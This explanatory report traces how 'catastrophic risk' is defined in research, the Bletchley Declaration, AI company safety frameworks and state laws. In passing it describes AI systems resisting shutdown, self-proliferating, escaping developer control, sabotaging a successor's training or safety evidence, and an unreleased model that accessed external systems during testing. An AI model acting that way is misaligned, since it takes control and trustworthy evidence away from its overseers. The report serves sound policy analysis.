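# Catastrophic risk in AI policy: what the term means, where its thresholds lie and how it relates to extinction

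## From global catastrophic risk to the Bletchley Declaration

Catastrophic risk is the usual name in AI policy for the worst harms that laws and company safety policies set out to prevent, but how large those harms must be depends heavily on who is using the term. Scholars who study global catastrophes mean events that kill millions of people. Legislators in California and New York, writing rules for the developers of the most capable AI models, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A pandemic that kills ten million people, a standard scholarly example of a global catastrophe, would cause 200,000 times as many casualties as the legislators' figure of 50.

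### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Scholars use three main terms, each of which includes the one before it. Extinction risk is the risk that every human being dies. Existential risk also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. Global catastrophic risk covers serious harm to people on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people but left civilisation able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe without being an existential one.

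According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, a 2025 review by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a 2008 volume he edited with Milan Cirkovic made "global catastrophic risk" prominent. The review started from 3,437 documents that mention either term and found that output grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI is the largest single subject, with climate change close behind. The common definition of a global catastrophic risk that the review reports has no numerical threshold. It covers risks that could kill a large share of humanity or badly reduce people's well-being across the world.

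Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use a grid to show existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. They describe a risk's severity by its scope (how many people it affects), intensity (how badly it affects them) and probability, and they plot scope against intensity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, which includes everyone who might exist in future. Intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal, which covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. On this grid a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the Spanish flu is global and endurable. Global catastrophic risks are at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity. Existential risks are the ones that are both trans-generational and terminal.

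Bostrom and Cirkovic also give a practical reason for treating existential risks separately. Humanity could not recover from an existential disaster and learn from it, so any defence has to be in place beforehand. In their view, how much worse such a disaster would be than a survivable catastrophe depends on contested questions of value, especially how much weight the lives of possible future people deserve.

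The categories do not nest perfectly. Bostrom and Cirkovic define an existential risk as one that threatens "the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic reduction in its quality of life. Read literally, the first part of this definition concerns intelligent life rather than human beings, whereas Jehn and colleagues refer simply to human extinction. A civilisation whose progress stopped permanently at a comfortable level might also lose most of its potential without suffering anything that would ordinarily be called a catastrophe.

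Philosophers have not settled the boundary of existential catastrophe either. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys possible definitions and finds several choices still open. One is whether to judge an event in hindsight, by what humanity actually lost, or at the time, by how much it worsened humanity's prospects. These approaches can give different results for a collapse of civilisation, which may look nearly hopeless when it happens but turn out centuries later to have been temporary. Another choice is whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. A definition based on expected value must also specify whose probabilities to use.

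### Numbers in the scholarship

Most readers who look for a numerical threshold find the one in Bostrom and Cirkovic's introduction. The two editors concede that the term "lacks a sharp definition" but give two reference points. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped. The editors deliberately leave the thousandfold range between these points vague.

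Ten million deaths is therefore an example well inside the category rather than the minimum, and the definition does not rule out a disaster that kills one million people.

*Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) lists the 2008 book among studies that posit "minimum damage thresholds", and gives its range as 10,000 to 10 million deaths or $1 billion to $1 trillion in damage. The death figures match the book, but the dollar figures are ten times too low at both ends. The book also doesn't set a minimum threshold of the kind the list implies.

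Other authors did set minimums, and these were far higher. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), sets the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or "a comparable impact", as quoted by Gizmodo. A tenth of the population in 2016 was roughly 750 million people, or 75 times the death toll of Bostrom and Cirkovic's pandemic. Baum and Barrett trace a higher threshold, a quarter of the world's population, to a 1999 work by Atkinson. That would have been about 1.5 billion people at the time.

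Which historical events count as global catastrophes depends on the threshold. In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic listed the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and the two world wars as past examples. Neither world war killed a tenth of the people then alive, and by most estimates the Spanish flu did not either, so the twentieth century had no global catastrophe under a 10 percent threshold based on deaths alone. The "comparable impact" clause might cover some of these events, but it gives no rule for making the comparison. Jehn and colleagues describe COVID-19 as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, which implies that it fell just short of being one, although Bostrom and Cirkovic had used an influenza pandemic as an example of the category.

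Nobody agreed on a single minimum. Bostrom and Cirkovic's explanation is that a precise cut-off "does not appear needful at this stage". A strict death count would have done little to help them lay a broad foundation for a new field, in which they wanted to study dangers together because the dangers share mechanisms. For example, an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot and dust.

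The definitions also measure different things. Bostrom and Cirkovic include worldwide tyranny and economic collapse among their candidates, neither of which implies a particular number of deaths. Some of the studies that Baum and Barrett cite define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of civilisation and makes it collapse. That threshold depends on how much damage civilisation can absorb, which nobody knows and which may change from decade to decade. A threshold set as a percentage of world population also changes, because the number of deaths it requires rises as the population grows. Numerical thresholds are most useful to people who need a question to have a definite answer. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, asks its users about a fall in the human population of at least 10 percent within five years.

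The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became U.S. law in December 2022, required the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks. Congress defined both terms without numbers. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk means only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship, which Bostrom counts as existential, is at most a global catastrophe in American law. The law's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and threats "arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". AI fits the last of these, though Congress did not name it there.

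Four senators introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) in the U.S. Senate in June of that year, with a definition covering events that would "harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation. The enacted version omits "destroy". The practical difference is probably small, because whatever destroys civilisation also harms it significantly. In an assessment carried out under the Act for the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) treat extinction as the far end of the same scale, writing of incidents that set civilisation back "or even result in human extinction".

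The same Act defines a third term, "catastrophic incident", which covers much smaller events. It means a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations or severe disruption "in an area", which could include a bad hurricane. The Act therefore uses "catastrophic" for events that can be as limited as a regional emergency, and reserves "global catastrophic" for the setback of civilisation. AI policy later used the word mostly without "global".

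### Extreme and societal-scale risks

In the spring of 2023, researchers writing about AI were using other words for very large harms. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called the risks "extreme". The paper, whose contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, proposed that developers test their general-purpose models for the ability to do exceptional damage. It gave two measures of "extreme". The first is the scale of impact, such as tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. The second is disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments and other human-led organisations.

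By the first measure, an extreme risk can be much smaller than a global catastrophe. Tens of thousands of deaths is only just above the earthquake that Bostrom and Cirkovic excluded from global catastrophes, and hundreds of billions of dollars falls in the range where they left the threshold vague. The second measure includes the disempowerment of human institutions everywhere, which would be an existential catastrophe by most definitions if it were permanent. "Extreme" in this paper therefore covers everything from a very bad regional disaster to the loss of humanity's future.

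Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to apply this broad category when evaluating a model, by asking whether it is capable of causing harm on this scale and whether it has a propensity to do so. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (the ability to break out of a controlled environment and spread). As a rule of thumb, they recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. They left out structural risks, which arise mainly from how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, because testing a single model reveals less about them.

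The best-known use of the word "extinction" in the AI debate came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit based in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence, which calls on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside "other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up the discussion.

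The sentence uses a narrow term, "extinction", and a broader one, "societal-scale risks". The word "other" makes extinction from AI one of these broader risks, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which can kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone. The Center for AI Safety describes its mission as reducing societal-scale risk from AI, but its publicity led with extinction. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) referred to the "Risk of Extinction from AI". CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* also used the narrower term, although Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had written to the broadcaster of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks".

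Neither the statement nor the press release defines "societal-scale". Critch and Russell (2023) defined it about two weeks later in *TASRA*. They distinguish harm at the scale of individual persons from harm "on the scale of an entire society", and add that harm to individuals and groups also qualifies once it is widespread enough. The definition does not specify a number of deaths. Their examples include war, pollution, mental illness, misinformation and injustice, as well as the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American share values within minutes.

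Critch and Russell sort these harms into six types according to who is accountable. Nobody is accountable for the first type, because the harm comes from the combined activity of many systems and their makers. The other five have an identifiable creator. They cover products whose effects are bigger than the creator expected, products whose effects are worse than expected, wilful indifference to side effects, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states. The first type is close to what Shevlane and colleagues had set aside as structural risk, so the two new terms cover different causes as well as different scales of harm.

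It also shows how a slow social harm could end in extinction. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional scenarios, companies automate their management step by step because slower competitors fail. Fully automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another, and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Supplies of arable land, drinking water and oxygen then dwindle. No single incident could be given a casualty figure, yet the possible outcomes include human extinction. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows a weakness in any definition that counts only the damage from discrete events.

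### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments jointly adopted the word "catastrophic" in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported for Bloomberg on 19 October that Britain had circulated a draft communiqué, dated 16 October, and that Sunak wanted other countries to accept the draft's language about catastrophic harm. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October.

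The final text is the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Comparing it with the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted shows what the negotiators kept and what they changed.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
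| Where the harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Specialised (narrow) AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Systems that put special responsibility on developers | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

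The final declaration kept the draft's "catastrophic" and replaced "significant" with "serious", which is if anything a stronger word. Elsewhere the language became milder. "Dangerous" recurs in the quoted parts of the draft but appears nowhere in the declaration. The largest change concerns loss of control. The draft described concretely how AI systems might try to gain influence at the expense of humans, while the declaration refers much more abstractly to "unintended issues of control". Neither version comes with an explanation, and the differences alone do not show which government asked for which change, or why.

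The sentence about catastrophe comes in a paragraph on "frontier" AI. The governments use the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and for some specialised systems that could cause comparable harm. They name two sources of substantial risk, intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, which they say arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. They then say there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". An earlier paragraph covers other worries, including bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content. The governments call all of these critically important but don't mention catastrophe there.

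Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration, including both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Japan, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the largest European states. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration's main achievement is the breadth of this support. The governments made modest commitments, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries, and meet again.

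The words "extinction" and "existential" do not occur in the declaration or in the quoted parts of the draft, so nothing in the reported drafting suggests that any government removed them. Researchers used to the nested terms could still read the declaration as covering extinction, because a catastrophe in that vocabulary has a minimum severity but no maximum. In June, Critch and Russell had taken the one-sentence statement on extinction to imply that catastrophic societal-scale risks in general deserved serious concern. That inference goes from the narrower term to the wider and does not work in reverse, since a government can accept the potential for catastrophic harm without accepting that AI might kill everyone. Two signatories could have endorsed the same sentence in good faith while one was thinking of a cyberattack on a power grid and the other of human extinction.

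The governments also did not define "catastrophic". They set no threshold for deaths, financial loss or geographical reach, and did not say whether the harm must come from one event or may build up over years. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some observers wanted more specificity. The declaration leaves the definition to the signatories, who may make "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances" and their own legal frameworks.

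## How AI companies define catastrophic risk and severe harm

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a numerical definition of catastrophic risk six weeks before the Bletchley summit. The definition was part of the first frontier framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits the most serious risks from its models. The non-profit METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

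### From an outcome to a safeguard

A company writing a framework decides which outcomes are bad enough to plan for, then works out which capabilities a model would need to help cause them. Each of these becomes a capability threshold, and once a model reaches it, the company is supposed to have particular safeguards in place. The pledge to set such thresholds dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies committed to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

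OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Terrorists without state backing could cause such harm with a known biological or chemical agent, but many lack the expertise. OpenAI therefore sets one of its biological-weapons thresholds, "High", at a model that gives meaningful help in creating a known threat to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field. It measures that help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. When a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI requires stronger security controls, and it requires safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company.

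OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold for biology. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent, or carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI warns that such an agent could cause millions of deaths. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The size of the disaster matters mainly when OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to decide which capabilities get a threshold. After that, the company works with the thresholds, because its testers can check whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work but cannot measure how many people would die as a result.

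### OpenAI's three definitions

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, defined catastrophic risk in a footnote as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, or kill or severely harm "many individuals". It did not specify how many people that meant. The footnote added that the term "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

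OpenAI's beta framework covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The concern with existential risk is clearest in the autonomy category. OpenAI placed models at the top of the autonomy scale if they could copy themselves and survive outside its control, or carry out AI research without people. It warned that automated research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which a system keeps improving its ability to improve.

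In April 2025 OpenAI replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm". It kept the same dollar figure but changed "many individuals" to "thousands of people". The new definition doesn't mention existential risk, although an event that killed everyone would still meet it. OpenAI also split up the model autonomy category and made self-improvement a separate category, under which it described risks to human control of the AI system. It said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size.

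Severity alone does not bring a capability under the framework's closest scrutiny. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the definition.
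- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

These criteria probably exclude more risks than the death-toll threshold does. In Critch and Russell's scenario, automated companies exhaust the world's water and oxygen. That harm would be severe and might well be irremediable, but it is not measurable in OpenAI's sense because no test of a single model would reveal it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. These include a model's ability to replicate and resist shutdown, its ability to undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear weapons. Persuasion, one of the four categories in 2023, is on neither list.

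OpenAI added a third definition on 28 May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and a public summary of the one it keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

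OpenAI's two current documents set very different thresholds. "Thousands of people" means at least 2,000, or 40 times the legal figure, and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, or 200 times the legal figure. OpenAI acknowledges the mismatch, writing that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" because it reflects the company's own evolving practices and is meant to advance the science of managing such risks.

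The terminology in OpenAI's newer governance framework is confusing. It uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and describes all of them as risks of "severe harm". In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" starts at thousands of casualties, whereas in the governance framework it includes an incident with 51 deaths. The governance framework also mentions only deaths, while California counts serious injuries as well. This omission is unlikely to matter legally, since OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and separately commits to managing catastrophic risks as the Californian law defines them.

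The capability thresholds barely changed. The governance framework's middle tier for biological and chemical threats repeats the High threshold almost word for word, including the references to novices and to the tools available in 2021, and its top tier repeats the Critical one. A model that would help a novice make a known pathogen is a concern whether the company is worried about 50 deaths or 5,000. Coverage changed more. OpenAI added harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and a broad category for loss of control, though it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

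When it announced the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, but within three months the company was preparing to replace it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards. The 2025 thresholds were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was working on a framework for safety during training.

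*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI's most recent account of its safeguards, follows a model from research through internal use to public release. It mainly covers containment, monitoring and protection against misuse. A company can change how it controls a dangerous model without changing how many deaths it counts as severe harm.

### Anthropic's move to "plain meaning"

Anthropic did the opposite and removed the numbers from its definition. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model had to cause the devastation directly, and it had to be devastation that would not have happened without the model. Four months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had used the same dollar figure for extreme risks but a higher death toll, in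 the tens of thousands.

Anthropic added in a footnote that "the long tail of catastrophes could be significantly worse than even this", so its figures indicated scale and did not set an upper limit. The footnote also excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, which Anthropic considered important but outside the policy's scope. OpenAI's 2023 definition did not exclude these processes.

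The figures were no longer prominent by May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defined twelve terms in its glossary, but catastrophic risk was not among them. Its main weapons threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The threshold did not specify how destructive the weapons had to be.

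Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) defines catastrophic risk in its first footnote. The term "refers generally" to the risk that advanced AI will cause "the most severe potential harms", and Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic says it uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". It addresses thresholds set by laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

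"Plain meaning" is a slightly odd description of this, because most English speakers would call a burst dam that killed 3,000 people a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have done the same for a disaster of that size if an AI model had directly caused it. Both examples in the 2026 footnote are far worse. The word "generally" leaves room for smaller disasters, but the definition no longer makes clear whether several thousand deaths would be enough.

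For weapons that already exist, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy considers whether a model could help people with basic training to make and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", which brings the size of the harm back into the threshold. For new weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. This second threshold covers weapons that could cause events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people, about a thousand times the "thousands of deaths" of 2023, and Jehn and colleagues placed it just short of a global catastrophe. At this threshold, at least, Anthropic's use of "catastrophic" has come close to the scholars'.

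Another threshold uses the scholarly term almost exactly. It concerns AI systems so widely trusted that sabotage by them could permanently and substantially raise the odds of "a later global catastrophe", even if the sabotage itself killed nobody. For example, an AI system might interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe.

Anthropic also changed what it commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. In 2023 it promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model. The 2026 policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if the careful ones stopped, those with the weakest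 protections would set the pace of development. Critics could reply that a definition that extends to existential threats matters less when the strictest measures are only recommendations.

Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53 is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic announced it in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and said the framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. The company said it would keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that sets out its view of best practice, even where that differs from the law.

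### Google DeepMind and Meta

The other two companies rely more on adjectives. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, addresses "severe risks" from the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further measures. Google DeepMind (2025) has said it designed the framework to address risks in proportion to their severity, but it doesn't specify in its statement of scope how severe a risk must be.

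Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, covers capabilities that "could lead to severe, large-scale outcomes". It also calls these "catastrophic risks" and divides them into chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta published this version in April 2026 as a more rigorous successor to its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* summarises the earlier framework as focusing on potential catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI drew on the 2025 framework for its own five criteria, so the two companies did not develop their different terms entirely independently.

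| Document | Date | Term | Number | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Not in the definition, which allows for much worse catastrophes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or "many" people harmed or killed | Expressly part of the definition |
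| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not in the definition |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Severe risk or severe harm | None in the statement of scope | Not in the statement of scope |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | April 2026 | Catastrophic risk | None in the statement of scope | Not in the statement of scope |
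| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Systemic risk, including California's catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Not in the definition |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | None in the definition | An example of what the term means |

A company that gives no number keeps more discretion, because its own staff judge what is severe. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the April update overall but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Even with a number, somebody would have to estimate whether a given model could contribute to thousands of deaths, and for now that is usually the company. But outsiders would have a fixed point from which to dispute the estimate.

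### Two definitions in one company

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a voluntary definition and a legal one. Suppose a model's expert advice helped somebody carry out a chemical attack that killed 60 people. The attack would pass the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework but fall far below "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, whether it counted would depend on what "the most severe potential harms" means. Conversely, a slow breakdown of global institutions could fit Anthropic's plain sense of "catastrophic risk" even if no single incident met the statutory definition.

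The same sentence can therefore mean different things in two documents from one company. If Anthropic reports under its voluntary policy that catastrophic risk from a model is low, it means only that the risk of harms on the scale of existential threats is low. There could still be a considerable chance of an incident that kills 100 people. A reader who knows the term only from Californian law would find the sentence much more reassuring than they should.

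Companies have sensible reasons to keep their own definitions separate from the statutory ones. Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority rather than cover every legal obligation. A company that copied a statutory threshold into its main safety policy would also have to choose between California's definition and the EU's, and revise the policy whenever legislators changed the figure. If the lower statutory threshold replaced the company's higher one, staff might spend their time on the many ways a model could contribute to 50 deaths and neglect the few ways it could contribute to millions.

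The drawback is that the most ambitious definition is also the easiest to change. Anthropic issued nine versions of its voluntary policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it could remove the reference to existential threats in the next one, but it cannot rewrite SB 53. Anthropic supported that law partly on the ground that it stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

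*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators in California and New York adopted the idea that developers should publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but they set the threshold for a catastrophe far below the thousands of deaths that Anthropic and OpenAI had specified.

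## The thresholds in California and New York law

California's first attempt to regulate the gravest harms from AI was SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill of 2024, which dealt with "critical harm". The term included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

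### From 100 people to 50

The figure of 100 people appeared in bills in both states in the summer of 2025. In June, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version, in which critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. On 8 July, Wiener's new Californian bill, SB 53, set its threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 100 people.

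| Text | Term | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
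| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

California's casualty threshold was halved to 50 in amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published for its hearing on 16 July. The committee explained at length why it wanted audits, a revenue threshold and faster reporting of emergencies, but its commentary on the amendments gives no reason for the new casualty figure. The only heading that might cover the change is "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The committee's September analysis doesn't explain it either.

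Legislators also narrowed the definition that summer. By September they had dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so a long series of smaller events no longer qualified. A single incident could still qualify, and now needed fewer victims to do so.

New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50 when it adopted California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026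 she signed the amending bill, S8828, which repealed and replaced the 2025 text. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the threshold at "more than fifty people". The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026. The threshold in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* is the same as California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical". The main difference is in enforcement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes Illinois as the first state to require AI developers to hire independent auditors, starting in 2028.

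### The parts of the definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted Californian text. The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but legislators defined neither word and specified no probability. They also left "serious injury" and "incident" undefined, so any account of how these words apply to a particular case is an interpretation that a court could reject.

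The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. On a natural reading, the model can be one cause among several, such as when a terrorist uses its advice to make a weapon. The developer's activity includes storing a model and using it internally, so a model the company never releases can also create a catastrophic risk.

An incident has to meet only one of the two thresholds, for casualties or for property damage. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies, although the Assembly committee's summary of the bill mentions only deaths. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, because the law does not combine the two. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a separate provision excludes any loss in the value of equity. New York has the same exclusion, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. If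 a model caused a stock market crash like the one in 2010, the fall in share prices would not count towards the $1 billion.

Finally, the harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
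- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item is narrower than it was in the July draft, which covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the enacted wording, an attack in which a hacker directs the model at every step probably falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. The first item, which concerns weapons, does cover help that a model gives to a human.

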